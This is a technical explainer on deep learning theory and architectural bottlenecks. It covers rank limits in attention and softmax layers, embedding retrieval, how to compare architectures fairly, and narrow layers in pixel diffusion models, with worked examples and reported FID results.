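Simon and colleagues claim in their paper's title that there will be a scientific theory of deep learning, and they cite results that can be predicted precisely from theory. One concerns the step size η. Near a minimum with curvature h, the loss is roughly ½hw², where w is the distance from the minimum, and a gradient step multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If η is 0.1 and h is 15, w halves and changes sign at each step. If h is 25, w grows by half at each step, so training becomes unstable when h exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here. When researchers train real networks on all the data at every step, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays close to it. Theorists can now explain why it stabilises there, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

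A second result lets developers tune a small transformer and use the same step-size setting for a large one. Normally the best step size changes with a transformer's width. By studying what happens as the width approaches infinity, theorists worked out how to adjust the starting weights and step sizes so that the best setting hardly changes. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well at practical widths.

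The equations that theorists can solve still leave out much of what real networks do. In one infinite-width limit, the mathematics is fairly easy, but the weights barely change during training and the network learns no new features. In another limit, the network does learn features, but theorists have no general solution for networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their parameters.

Sceptics say that decades of work have not produced a theory, and that solvable models are far too simple to explain language models. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers have only recently had successful large networks to study, and that partial theories are already useful. In *Quick paper review*, a critic who is not among the field's deepest pessimists objects that their paper makes a case for investing in this research but doesn't show that a theory will come. The critic probably also finds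 the existing results less useful than they do. The objection is fair, because the step-size results refute the claim that theory can't predict anything about large networks but don't show that the separate results will combine into one theory.

### Choosing an architecture

Inception and the three-layer MLP that Zhang and colleagues trained have similar numbers of parameters and both fit the true labels perfectly, but Inception classifies 86% of new images correctly and the MLP 52%. One reason is that Inception, a convolutional network, uses the same weights at every position in an image, so it can recognise a pattern it learned in one corner when the pattern appears in another. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis of gradient descent does not explain why some architectures generalise better than others.

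Even this familiar reason does not lead to reliable predictions. Image transformers don't have to treat all positions alike, yet Wilson cites evidence that after training they can do so more consistently than convolutional networks. According to Simon and colleagues, researchers debated for years which of the two designs was better, until experiments with matched data, computation and training methods showed that they performed similarly.

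In principle, one could compare architectures by calculation. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) proposes computing the probability that each architecture, with its weights still random, would produce the correct labels for a dataset. If that probability were 10⁻⁶ for one design and 10⁻⁹ for another, the data would favour the first by a factor of 1,000. The book offers a blueprint for the calculation but stresses that the better architecture depends heavily on the data and the task. The calculation would therefore need a mathematical description of the data, which Simon and colleagues list as an open problem. They also say it is unclear why Adam trains language models better than simpler methods do. For most design choices, developers train the candidates and compare the results.

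## What an architectural bottleneck is

When developers compare architectures, one of the things they vary is how wide each part of the network is. A bottleneck is a point where information must pass through fewer dimensions than before or after it. Image classifiers, language models and image generators all have layers that go by this name. (The name also covers concept bottlenecks, in which each unit of a layer stands for a concept that people have chosen, but such a layer need not be narrow.)

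The simplest bottleneck replaces one matrix with two smaller ones. Suppose a layer turns 768 numbers into 768 new ones. A full matrix needs 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights for this. A bottleneck of width 128 compresses the 768 numbers to 128 with one matrix and expands them back to 768 with another, which takes 2 × 768 × 128 = 196,608 weights, a third as many.

Whatever values training gives these weights, the product of the two matrices has a rank of at most 128. The input can therefore change along 640 independent directions without affecting the output. Adding a nonlinear function between the two matrices would not change this, because the first matrix has already removed those changes.

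### Fewer weights and lost information

People often treat saving parameters and discarding information as the same thing, but a layer can do either without the other. Here are four ways to turn 768 numbers into 768:

| Design | Weights | Directions it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| One full matrix | 589,824 | 768 |
| Through 128 dimensions | 196,608 | 128 |
| Through 512 dimensions | 786,432 | 512 |
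| Three separate 256 × 256 matrices, each for a third of the numbers | 196,608 | 768 |

A bottleneck saves weights only if it is narrower than half the width of the layer, here 384. At 512 it has a third more weights than the full matrix and still blocks 256 directions. The three separate matrices have exactly as many weights as the bottleneck of width 128. They can't combine numbers from different thirds of the input, but they can pass every direction.

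Whether a narrow layer loses information depends on its inputs. If the 768 numbers vary along only 100 directions, a width of 128 is enough to pass on all the information. A layer can also hold more features than it has dimensions if few of them occur at once, as in the earlier example of three features in two dimensions.

The amount of computation can vary independently of both. A convolutional layer with 36,864 weights does about 116 million multiplications on a grid of 56 by 56 positions, because it uses every weight at each position. Mixture-of-experts layers, such as Kimi K3's, greatly reduce computation without narrowing the residual stream.

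### Routes around the narrow point

By definition, information *must* pass through the narrow point, but many layers called bottlenecks fail this test. A famous example is in ResNet, the image classifier introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). The network holds a list of numbers, called channels, for each position in the image. A bottleneck block compresses 256 channels to 64, applies a filter that combines neighbouring positions, and expands the result to 256 again. The block has about 70,000 weights, whereas two such filters at the full width would have 1.2 million.

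The block then adds its result to its input:

y = F(x) + x

F(x) can vary along only 64 directions at each position, but x goes around the narrow layers at full width. If all the weights in F were zero, the block would still pass on its whole input. So the bottleneck limits what one block can add to its input, but the network as a whole has no bottleneck there.

Kaiming He and colleagues say they chose the bottleneck design to limit training time. Deeper networks without narrow layers also became more accurate, but they were less efficient. ResNet-50, which uses bottleneck blocks, misclassified 22.85% of images, compared with 24.52% for a 34-layer network without them that used nearly the same amount of computation. But ResNet-50 also had 16 more layers and four times as many channels between blocks, so the comparison isn't evidence that narrowing improves accuracy.

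Layers in a transformer pass information to each other only through the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, the stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP has 3,072 neurons. The virtual weights between the neurons of one MLP and those of the next form a matrix of 9.4 million entries with a rank of at most 768, so the stream is a bottleneck between MLPs. It is less clear whether the stream is too narrow for the model's features, because nobody knows how many features a real model has.

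### Attention heads

A single attention head in Llama-7B is 128 dimensions wide, so it can carry at most 128 directions of information from one token to another. But the 32 heads of a layer together have 32 × 128 = 4,096 dimensions, as many as the residual stream, so the layer can use every direction in it.

Each head is also limited in where it can attend, and adding heads doesn't remove this limit. The scores that match n tokens with one another form an n × n table, whose rank is at most the width of the head. Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, proved that a head can produce any pattern of attention if it is at least as wide as the text is long and the tokens' vectors are linearly independent. A narrower head can't always do so. Their smallest example has a one-dimensional head and two tokens, with the vectors 1 and 0. The second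 token's query is a multiple of 0, so its scores are both zero and it attends equally to the two tokens, whatever the head's parameters are.

They also trained BERT-large, a language model with a stream of 1,024 dimensions, with different numbers of heads and a constant 336 million parameters:

| Heads | Width of each head | Score on question answering | Accuracy on judging whether one sentence follows from another |
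|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 90.89 ± 0.15 | 85.0 ± 0.2 |
| 16 | 64 | 90.61 ± 0.14 | 84.5 ± 0.4 |
| 32 | 32 | 90.45 ± 0.08 | 84.4 ± 0.2 |

Most of the training texts had 128 tokens, and the scores fell once the heads had fewer dimensions than that, as the theorem would suggest, but by no more than about half a point. Models with heads of 128 dimensions now work well on texts of many thousands of tokens, so they evidently don't need arbitrary patterns of attention. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found that with wider heads, a model with a stream of 512 dimensions could match BERT-large, so widening one part of a network can make up for narrowing another.

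### Latent attention

While generating text, a language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. With 64 heads of 128 dimensions, this takes 2 × 64 × 128 = 16,384 numbers per token in each layer. Multi-head latent attention, a design from DeepSeek, instead stores one compressed vector of 512 numbers, plus 64 numbers for a key that carries the token's position. The total is 576 numbers, about 28 times fewer, and all the heads derive their keys and values from them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 uses latent attention of this size.

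This is a bottleneck between tokens, because everything a layer moves from one token to another must first fit into the 512 numbers. It doesn't narrow the token's own vector, which continues through the residual stream. Grouped-query attention, an older way to save memory, has several heads share the same keys and values. *Tucker Attention* (2026) gives the rank limit for this design as the number of shared key heads times their width, so eight key heads with 128 dimensions each can pass up to 1,024 directions.

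Latent attention might also improve quality. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports only that it performs comparably to full attention. In *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2.9 billion parameters from scratch and found latent attention slightly better. They measured perplexity on seven collections of text and accuracy on seven tests of common-sense reasoning. They also retrained some of the models with a gate, an extra learned factor that scales the output of attention.

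| Type of attention | Average perplexity | Average accuracy | Average perplexity with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 13.860 | 57.81% | not reported |
| Grouped-query | 14.139 | 57.89% | 13.806 |
| Latent | 13.727 | 58.75% | 13.642 |

Latent attention had a perplexity about 1% lower than full attention and was better on six of the seven collections. Liu and colleagues were promoting a variant of their own, so they had little reason to favour the original design over full attention. But latent attention has fewer weights, and they enlarged the MLPs to give all models the same number of parameters, so they tested the bottleneck together with larger MLPs. Larger MLPs don't guarantee a gain, because the grouped-query model also had them and had a higher perplexity than full attention.

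The gate lowered the perplexity of grouped-query attention by 0.33, more than twice the difference between latent and full attention. A change unrelated to the bottleneck can affect perplexity more than the bottleneck does. The tables also give only one figure for each model, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. The results are good evidence that latent attention does no harm at this size, but weak evidence that it helps.

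### Outputs that a narrow network cannot produce

Some limits are certain because they follow from geometry. A language model computes the score of each possible next token as the dot product of its final vector with a vector for that token. If these vectors have only one dimension and three tokens have the values 1, 0 and −1, a final vector h gives them the scores h, 0 and −h. For h = 1 the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and for h = −1 the order is reversed. The middle token never gets more than a third, whatever the rest of the network computes.

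Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, proved the general result, which takes its name from the function that turns scores into probabilities. Imagine a table A with a row for every context, a column for every token, and the true log-probabilities as entries. The model's scores form a table of the same shape, whose rank is at most the width d of the final vector. Adding the same number to every score in a row doesn't change the probabilities, but this freedom changes the rank by at most one. So if

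d < rank(A) − 1

the model must be wrong about at least one context. Kimi K3's vocabulary is about 22 times as large as its width, so the limit could still apply to the largest models. Yang and colleagues argue that the rank of natural language is high but admit that this is hard to prove.

Their remedy computes several sets of probabilities and averages them, which removes the limit on rank. On a standard collection of news text, this lowered perplexity from 57.3 to 54.44, with 22 million parameters instead of 24 million. Earlier researchers had found that widening the final vector beyond a few hundred dimensions didn't help, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) argues that the gain may not come from the higher rank, because averaging also adds weights and amounts to an additional layer.

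Search systems have a similar limit. An embedding model turns every document and every query into a vector, and the system returns the documents with the highest dot products. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions are necessary if every possible set of k documents out of n should be the answer to some query. Each right document must score higher than each wrong one by at least 2γ, where γ is called the margin. Queries with different answers must then point in sufficiently different directions, and only so many such directions fit into d dimensions. The result is

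d ≥ log(number of possible sets) / log(1 + 1/γ)

With a million documents and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 12 dimensions for pairs of documents and 425 for sets of 100. Most embeddings used for web search have fewer than 1,000 dimensions.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* They proved that embeddings can come close to the best possible margin using a number of dimensions that grows only logarithmically with the number of documents. Going from a million documents to a billion would take only about 1.5 times as many dimensions. They also showed that the best margin for sets of k documents is about 1/(2√k), even with unlimited dimensions. For k = 100 this is 0.05, so the margin used to get the figure of 425 is impossible at any width. With a margin of 0.05, the formula gives 335.

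If the margin can be tiny, the necessary width is much smaller. Five dimensions are enough for all pairs among any number of documents, but for 46 documents the known construction guarantees a margin of only about 10⁻⁸, so a tiny change to a document would alter the results.

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short documents about what people like and queries such as "who likes apples?". Each query has two correct documents, and nearly every pair among 46 of the documents is the answer to some query. Embedding models with up to 4,096 dimensions struggled to get 20% of the correct documents into their first 100 results. In a version with only those 46 documents, the best models still placed fewer than 60% of the correct ones in their top two results.

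Width can't be the main reason for these failures. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly instead of training a model to produce them, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents. According to *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026), two later studies also concluded that geometry is not the primary difficulty in LIMIT, and suggested causes such as general failures of learning. A network can perform far below the limit its width sets, so poor results from a narrow network don't prove it is too narrow.

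### What a fair comparison requires

Kaiming He and colleagues carefully tested the effect of shortcuts, the connections that carry x around a block. Shortcuts add no weights, so the researchers could compare networks with the same number of parameters, depth, width and computation. With 18 layers, the error was almost the same with shortcuts (27.88%) as without them (27.94%). With 34 layers, it was 25.03% with shortcuts and 28.54% without. To check whether the networks without shortcuts were merely slow to learn, the researchers trained them three times as long, but the deeper ones still did worse than the shallower ones.

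Bottlenecks change the number of weights, so nobody can keep everything else equal. A claim that a bottleneck improves quality has to state what was equal. Replacing a 768 × 768 matrix with a bottleneck of width 128 saves 393,216 weights, and a researcher could do several things with them:

| What stays equal | Use of the saved weights | Meaning of a better result |
|---|---|---|
| The width of the rest of the network | None | A smaller network did better |
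| The number of parameters | For example, 256 more MLP neurons | The bottleneck and the extra neurons together did better |
| The amount of computation | Anything that takes the same computation, such as more layers | The new design made better use of the same budget |

A gain at equal width is the strongest evidence for the bottleneck, but it could still come from having fewer weights. To check, the researcher could train a network with three separate 256 × 256 matrices, which together have the same number of weights as the bottleneck and can pass all 768 directions. If that network improved as much, the narrowness would not be the cause.

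Both networks also need tuning, because a step size chosen for one can make the other look worse than it is. Anyone who tries ten widths and keeps the best should choose it on data not used in the final comparison, because otherwise chance will bias the result towards the bottleneck.

Finally, training the same network twice gives different results. He and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet five times and got an average error of 6.61%, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points and a best run of 6.43%. So if another design had an error of 6.4% in a single run, that would be weak evidence that it was better. With several runs of each design, researchers can compare the average gain with the spread between runs, as they can with Bhojanapalli and colleagues' figures for BERT-large.

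## Experiments in which a narrower layer improved generated images

Some of the clearest gains from narrowing a layer come from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, made the input layer of such a model much narrower and changed almost nothing else, and its images scored better. The importance of this result depends on what the network predicts and on how researchers score images.

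### How a diffusion model makes an image

For each training example, the computer takes a clean image x, draws random noise ε of the same size and mixes the two:

z = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

The mixture z is pure noise at t = 0 and the clean image at t = 1. The network receives z and t, usually with a label such as "coral reef", and predicts the image x, the noise ε, or the velocity v = x − ε, which is the direction from the noise to the image.

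Suppose a colour value in the image is 0.8, the noise for it is −0.4 and t is 0.25. Then z is −0.1 and v is 1.2. Anyone who knows z, t and one of the colour value, the noise and v can calculate the other two. For example, the colour value is z + (1 − t)·v = −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8.

The model generates a new image by starting from random noise at t = 0 and moving towards t = 1 in small steps, adding the step length times the velocity at each step. With 50 steps the step length is 0.02, so the value in the example would move from −0.1 to −0.076. Many images could have led to the same mixture, so the network can't determine the exact one, and training with squared error pushes its prediction towards their average. Early predictions are therefore blurry and sharpen as t rises.

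Diffusion models were originally designed to predict the clean image. In 2020, researchers found that predicting the noise gave much better results, and most later models predict noise or velocity. Li and He argue that because the three quantities are mathematically interchangeable, few people asked which one the network itself should output.

Li and He used a transformer, which takes tokens as input, so they cut each image into square patches. A 256 by 256 pixel image with three colour values per pixel contains 196,608 numbers, which they split into 256 patches of 768 numbers each. One matrix turns each patch into a token vector, the transformer processes the vectors, and another matrix turns each processed vector back into 768 numbers. The smallest version of their model, JiT-B (for "Just image Transformers"), uses 768-dimensional token vectors and has about 131 million parameters.

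### How researchers score the images

The usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. A version of the image classifier Inception turns every image into a list of 2,048 activations. For each set, researchers calculate the mean of these lists, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how the activations vary separately and together. Then

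FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With only one activation, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones have 5 and 1, the FID is 4 + 1 = 5. Lower is better. Li and He generated 50,000 images, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes in the photo collection ImageNet, and compared them with ImageNet's training images.

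The score also depends on a setting called classifier-free guidance. The model predicts once with the class label and once without it, and exaggerates the difference. If the prediction is 0.5 with the label and 0.2 without it, a guidance scale of 2 gives 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.8. Stronger guidance makes images more typical of their class but less varied. The best scale differs from model to model, so Li and He searched scales from 1 to 4 separately for every model they trained, which removes one common source of unfair comparisons.

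### Predicting the image instead of the noise

Li and He start from the manifold assumption that natural images occupy only a small, low-dimensional part of the space of all possible pixel values. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels are related, so someone who knows a few of them can often guess the rest. Noise has no such pattern, so a network that outputs noise has to carry all 768 noise values of a patch from input to output, while a network that outputs the image can discard most of them.

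The first experiment used artificial data. It trained small MLPs, with 256 neurons per layer, to generate points from a two-dimensional pattern embedded in spaces of 2 to 512 dimensions. Networks that predicted noise or velocity did poorly with 16 dimensions and failed with 512. Networks that predicted the clean data still worked with 512, although their layers were only half that wide.

The experiment on photographs compared two image sizes. For the 64 by 64 pixel images, Li and He reduced only the patch size, keeping the number of tokens and the width of the vectors the same. They measured the error in three ways, by converting the network's output into an image, noise or a velocity before comparing it with the truth. The table gives the FID after 200 epochs (passes through the training data).

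| Image size | Error measured on | Network predicts image | Network predicts noise | Network predicts velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 (768 numbers per patch) | Image | 10.14 | 379.21 | 107.55 |
| | Noise | 10.45 | 394.58 | 126.88 |
| | Velocity | 8.62 | 372.38 | 96.53 |
| 64 × 64 (48 numbers per patch) | Image | 5.76 | 6.20 | 6.12 |
| | Noise | 3.56 | 4.02 | 3.76 |
| | Velocity | 3.55 | 3.63 | 3.46 |

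With small patches, it makes little difference whether the network predicts the image, the noise or the velocity, though velocity prediction has the best single score. With large patches, only image prediction works. Neither a different error measure nor training at four different noise levels made the other two work. Across those noise levels, noise prediction never scored below 355 and velocity prediction never below 96 (lower is better). The network's vectors have as many dimensions as a patch has numbers, but they must also carry other information, such as the patch's position.

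*One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) repeated the comparison for models that produce an image in one step instead of fifty. At 64 by 64 pixels, predicting the image gave an FID of 3.80 and predicting a velocity gave 3.82. At 256 by 256, predicting the image gave 9.56 and predicting a velocity gave 164.89. Li and He were among the paper's authors, so this is not an independent replication.

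Other groups found a smaller effect. In *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (Plocher, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2026), switching from velocity to image prediction improved FID from 104.69 to 89.64 in a different kind of pixel generator. In *PixelDiT*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a plain transformer to predict velocity from patches of 768 numbers and got an FID of 9.84 after 80 epochs, whereas Li and He's velocity model had failed at the same patch size. Their vectors had 1,152 dimensions, compared with 768 in Li and He's model. This fits the idea that velocity prediction mainly needs enough width, but the two networks also differ in depth and training.

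### A narrower input layer

If image prediction lets a network discard information, the input layer may not need its full width. Li and He replaced the matrix that reads each patch with two matrices that form a bottleneck of width d′, as in the first example of the previous section. The pixels can enter JiT only through these matrices, so this is a bottleneck in the strict sense, unlike the one in ResNet.

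Bottleneck widths from 32 to 512 improved FID by up to about 1.3 points. FID was 8.62 without the bottleneck and 7.48 with a width of 128, which Li and He adopted for their smaller models. The model did not fail even at a width of 16, which is 48 times narrower than the patch.

The model can tolerate this because the narrow layer limits only the information that passes through the network. The sampling procedure calculates the velocity for each step as (x − z)/(1 − t), where x is the network's predicted image and z is the complete noisy image, so the noise that the network discarded is still available.

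Li and He called it surprising that a bottleneck could improve quality, but also "not entirely unexpected", because researchers have long used bottlenecks to encourage networks to learn low-dimensional representations. Their argument about manifolds explains well why narrowing does little harm, but less well why it helps, since a full-width layer could also learn to ignore the useless directions. They did no experiment to find out why it doesn't.

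The comparison controls for size and computation better than most. At a width of 128, the two small matrices save about 0.4 million weights, or 0.3% of the model's total, and about the same share of its computation. Saving weights can't explain the improvement, because FID also improved at a width of 512, where a bottleneck has more weights than the full matrix. Every model also had its own best guidance scale.

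Li and He did not report repeated runs with different random seeds. Several bottleneck widths beat the full-width model, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But all of them are compared with the same full-width model, so one unlucky run of that model would make them all look better. The published comparison also covers only the smallest model at one image size. The gain is about as large as those from unrelated changes, such as adding 32 extra tokens that carry the class label, which improved FID by 1.2.

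The model still worked with a bottleneck at higher resolutions, where patches are much larger. With an improved version of JiT-B and a bottleneck of width 128, Li and He got an FID of 4.37 for images of 256 by 256 pixels, 4.64 for 512 by 512 and 4.82 for 1,024 by 1,024. At 1,024 by 1,024, each patch has 12,288 numbers, 96 times the width of the bottleneck. All three models use 256 patches and have between 131 and 141 million parameters.

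### Later tests

Plocher and colleagues published the most independent test in August 2026. Their generator fills in an image a few patches at a time. A transformer processes the existing patches, and a separate small MLP removes the noise from each new patch. They placed a bottleneck of width 128 between the noisy patch and this MLP.

JiT already has a narrow input layer. *Advanced Pixel Diffusion Model with Guided Sparse Global Refinement* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also narrowed the first two of JiT's twelve transformer blocks, then widened the vectors again.

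| Experiment | FID before narrowing | FID after | Parameters before | Parameters after | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and He | 8.62 | 7.48 | about 131 million | 0.4 million fewer | 200 |
| Plocher and colleagues, no guidance | 85.05 | 71.04 | 182.3 million | 182.3 million | 200 |
| You and colleagues | 13.7 | 12.9 | 131 million | 114 million | 50 |
| You and colleagues, no guidance | 78.9 | 77.9 | 131.3 million | 114.9 million | 50 |

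The 14-point improvement in FID that Plocher and colleagues found is much larger than the others, but their images were poor at that stage. Even their finished pixel model had an FID of 43.60 without guidance, and it was still improving when training ended. The bottleneck may have helped the model learn faster without making the eventual result much better. The Inception Score, which rises when a classifier confidently recognises a wide variety of objects, only went from 23.36 to 24.62. The next change had a larger effect. It kept the bottleneck, widened the MLP behind it and gave that MLP more direct access to the transformer's output, which lowered FID from 71.04 to 42.39 and added 39 million parameters.

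You and colleagues call the gain from their narrow blocks marginal. It is still notable, because the narrower network also had 12.5% fewer parameters and needed 16.9% less computation. They got a bigger improvement by adding a second training target, a rough version of the clean image that the narrow blocks had to produce by themselves. This lowered FID from 12.9 to 11.7 with guidance and from 77.9 to 74.7 without. But they did not test the extra target on a full-width network, so part of the improvement may not come from narrowness.

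*Learning Representations to Guide Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested a bottleneck in another place, the internal summary of the image that the model learns and uses to guide generation. After 600 epochs, a summary width of 128 gave a better FID (2.64) than a width of 512 (2.89). The order seems to have been different after 200 epochs, so the best width may depend on the length of training. Without any bottleneck, guidance with the summary made the images much worse. The paper's explanation is that a wide summary can copy the pixels instead of describing the image.

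All these comparisons report a single FID for each network, so none shows how much FID varies between training runs. Several groups have found gains, which is better evidence than any single result. But the studies are not fully independent, because most of the later designs start from JiT and its training recipe.

### Cases where narrowing failed

A bottleneck is harmful if the network has to output something that doesn't fit through it. *Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models* (2026) varied the width of the input layer in a simplified transformer with about 22 million parameters, using small photographs. Noise prediction did badly with a narrow layer and recovered as the layer widened, as a theorem in the paper predicts. With patches of 2 by 2 pixels, which contain only 12 numbers, the layer was wider than the patch and all three prediction targets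 worked equally well.

Velocity prediction can also benefit from a narrow layer if the noise reaches the output by another route. In *What kills v-prediction?* (2026), the main transformer receives the patch through a bottleneck, while the final part of the network receives the complete noisy patch separately. Narrowing the transformer's input consistently improved FID, and the best width was 128. The gain therefore does not require image prediction, and seems to depend on the transformer being able to discard the noise, either because the output does not require it or because another part of the network supplies it.

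Narrowing can also remove information that the output needs. *JVT* (2026) applied the same approach to video, where a token covers an area of several frames. For two ways of building tokens, quality did not steadily rise or fall with the width of the bottleneck, and the paper suggests that a very narrow layer discards information about space and motion. With a third, which processes each frame first, quality kept improving as the bottleneck widened, but the model became much less efficient. These tests used smaller training batches than the paper's main experiments, so the best widths might differ at full scale.

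### The width of compressed images

Most image generators avoid large patches by working on compressed images. This design is called latent diffusion. An autoencoder's encoder turns an image into a smaller set of numbers (the latent), and its decoder turns the latent back into an image. The diffusion model generates only latents. In the version Plocher and colleagues used, a latent has 16 numbers for each of 256 positions, or 4,096 in total, which is one forty-eighth as many as the original image.

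A wider latent preserves more of the image, which improves reconstruction, meaning how closely the decoded image matches the original. But the diffusion model has to learn to generate everything the latent records. Suppose a wide latent stores the exact position of every blade of grass. The decoder can redraw a particular lawn faithfully, but the diffusion model has to learn which arrangements of grass are plausible. If a narrower latent records only that there is a lawn, the decoder can fill in the grass by itself.

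You et al. credit Yao, Yang and Wang (2025) with describing this conflict between reconstruction and generation. Yao et al. found that wider latents improved reconstruction but required a much larger diffusion model and longer training to generate images of the same quality. To address this, they trained the autoencoder so that its latents resemble the activations of an image-recognition network. In the results Li and He collected, this approach reached an FID of 1.35, compared with 2.27 for an earlier model of the same size with a standard autoencoder. The training recipe had also improved, so not all of the difference comes from the latents.

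Representation autoencoders, which Zheng, Ma, Tong and Xie introduced in 2025, use an already trained image-recognition network, such as DINOv2, as the encoder, so only the decoder needs training. DINOv2 produces 768 numbers for each of 256 positions, which gives the latent as many numbers as the image. The method reached an FID of 1.13, better than any other system in Li and He's comparison, even though such a large latent should be very hard to generate by the reasoning above. It required a diffusion model with a wide final part, and the model and its decoder together have about 1.25 billion parameters, compared with about 0.72 billion for the standard design.

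Plocher and colleagues compared several kinds of latent in their own generator. MAE is another image-recognition network, trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. The reconstruction error in the table is LPIPS, which uses a network's activations to estimate how different two images look.

| What the model generates | Numbers per position | Reconstruction error | FID without guidance | FID with the best guidance |
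|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard latent | 16 | 0.14 | 15.98 | 3.19 |
| MAE features | 768 | 0.11 | 28.00 | 12.69 |
| DINOv2 features | 768 | 0.255 | 6.43 | 6.43 |
| Pixels | 768 | none | 43.60 | 8.70 |

Neither width nor reconstruction accuracy predicts how well the model generates images. Of the three latents, MAE features allow the most accurate reconstruction and DINOv2 features the least, but the images generated from MAE features are much worse. DINOv2 features and pixels have the same width, yet without guidance DINOv2 features score best and pixels score worst. The comparison between MAE and DINOv2 is not quite even, because the researchers used the settings they had chosen for DINOv2, and the MAE scores appear to come from 10,000 images instead of 50,000. However, the difference in the number of images can't explain such a large gap.

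The generator's own width also matters. For DINOv2 features, a wider MLP with more direct access to the transformer's output lowered FID from 7.59 to 6.30, and widening it further lowered FID to 5.33. These changes doubled the number of parameters, from about 125 million to 255 million. Predicting the clean features instead of the velocity slightly worsened FID, from 9.54 to 10.70, whereas it improved the results with pixels.

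### How far FID matches what a viewer sees

FID is reliable for large differences. An FID of 372 means that the images don't look like photographs at all, so a model that scores 8.62 is clearly better. FID also gets worse when images lack detail. Images from Li and He's 256-pixel model scored 2.45 when enlarged to 512 pixels, while images generated directly at 512 pixels by a model of similar size scored 1.78.

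The gains from bottlenecks are mostly around one point, and it is unclear whether a viewer would notice them, because the studies rely on automatic scores rather than viewers' ratings. The size of a gain also depends on the test. The narrow blocks of You and colleagues improved FID by 6% with guidance but only 1% without it, so a gain in points doesn't show how much better the images look.

FID also combines the realism of individual images and the variety of the whole set into one score. Researchers can measure these separately with precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real images that resemble generated ones. In Plocher and colleagues' tests, the DINOv2 model had a precision of 0.853 and a recall of 0.301. With guidance, the model with standard latents had a precision of 0.757 and a recall of 0.507. The standard-latent model's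 FID was about half as high (3.19 compared with 6.43), although a smaller share of its images resembled real ones. Someone who looked at one image at a time might well prefer the DINOv2 model, whose images Plocher and colleagues describe as very natural-looking.

In some pictures of two animals, the DINOv2 model also merged their bodies, although the fur and the species looked right. FID compares averages over thousands of images, so it can't identify such a picture. It also can't distinguish new images from copies. Li and He compare their images with the training photographs, so a model that reproduced those photographs exactly would have a nearly perfect score.

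A narrow latent can also destroy details that matter to a viewer but hardly affect the score. Yu, Xiong and colleagues edited a photograph to replace a bicycle with a motorcycle. Two latent diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, drew the motorcycle correctly but garbled the small writing on the wall behind it. Encoding and decoding the photograph without editing it also distorted the writing. The researchers' own model, which works directly on pixels, kept the writing legible.

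## Explanations of why a narrower layer can help

Li and He's model still worked when its narrow input layer passed each patch of 768 numbers through as few as 16 dimensions, and its FID improved from 8.62 to 7.48 when they set the layer's width to 128. Most of the published work explains why narrowing the layer does no harm, but not why it helps.

### Noise that never reaches the network

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Noise-Transmission Burden of Diffusion Network*, calculated how much a narrow input layer must cost a network that predicts noise. Dividing the noisy mixture z = t·x + (1 − t)·ε by t gives

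y = x + σε, with σ = (1 − t)/t

so σ is the strength of the noise relative to the image. It is 1 at t = 0.5 and 4 at t = 0.2.

In a simple example, a clean patch has two pixels, both with the value 3, and the input layer passes on only the average of the noisy pixels. If σ is 1 and the noise is (0.5, −1.5), the noisy patch is (3.5, 1.5) and the layer passes on 2.5. If the network correctly infers that the clean patch is (3, 3), it can calculate that the noise averages −0.5, but not how the noise differs between the two pixels, so its best prediction of the noise is (−0.5, −0.5). Subtracting that prediction from the noisy patch gives (4, 2), which is wrong by 1 at each pixel. A network that predicts the image instead of the noise would output (3, 3).

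The general argument is similar. A layer of rank r passes on r of the d directions in its input. The noise along the other d − r directions never reaches the network, and the network can't infer it, because random noise along one direction reveals nothing about the noise along a perpendicular one. The best guess for it is zero, which has an expected squared error of 1 per direction, or d − r in total. To turn the predicted noise f into an image, one calculates y − σf, which multiplies the squared error by σ². So

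squared error of the image ≥ σ²(d − r)

however large the rest of the network is. Image prediction has no such limit. A network that always output the average image would have a squared error equal to the variance of the images at every noise level, and the best possible network does at least as well as that.

For Li and He's patches, d is 768 and r is 128, so the minimum error is 640 per patch at σ = 1 and 10,240 at σ = 4. Kang and colleagues trained the smallest JiT model with this bottleneck and measured the errors on 2,000 photographs outside its training set. The table gives these errors per colour value, with colours scaled from −1 to 1.

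| t | σ | Minimum for noise prediction | Measured, noise prediction | Measured, image prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8333 | 0.8339 | 0.0157 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0.0419 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 300.833 | 300.836 | 0.110 |

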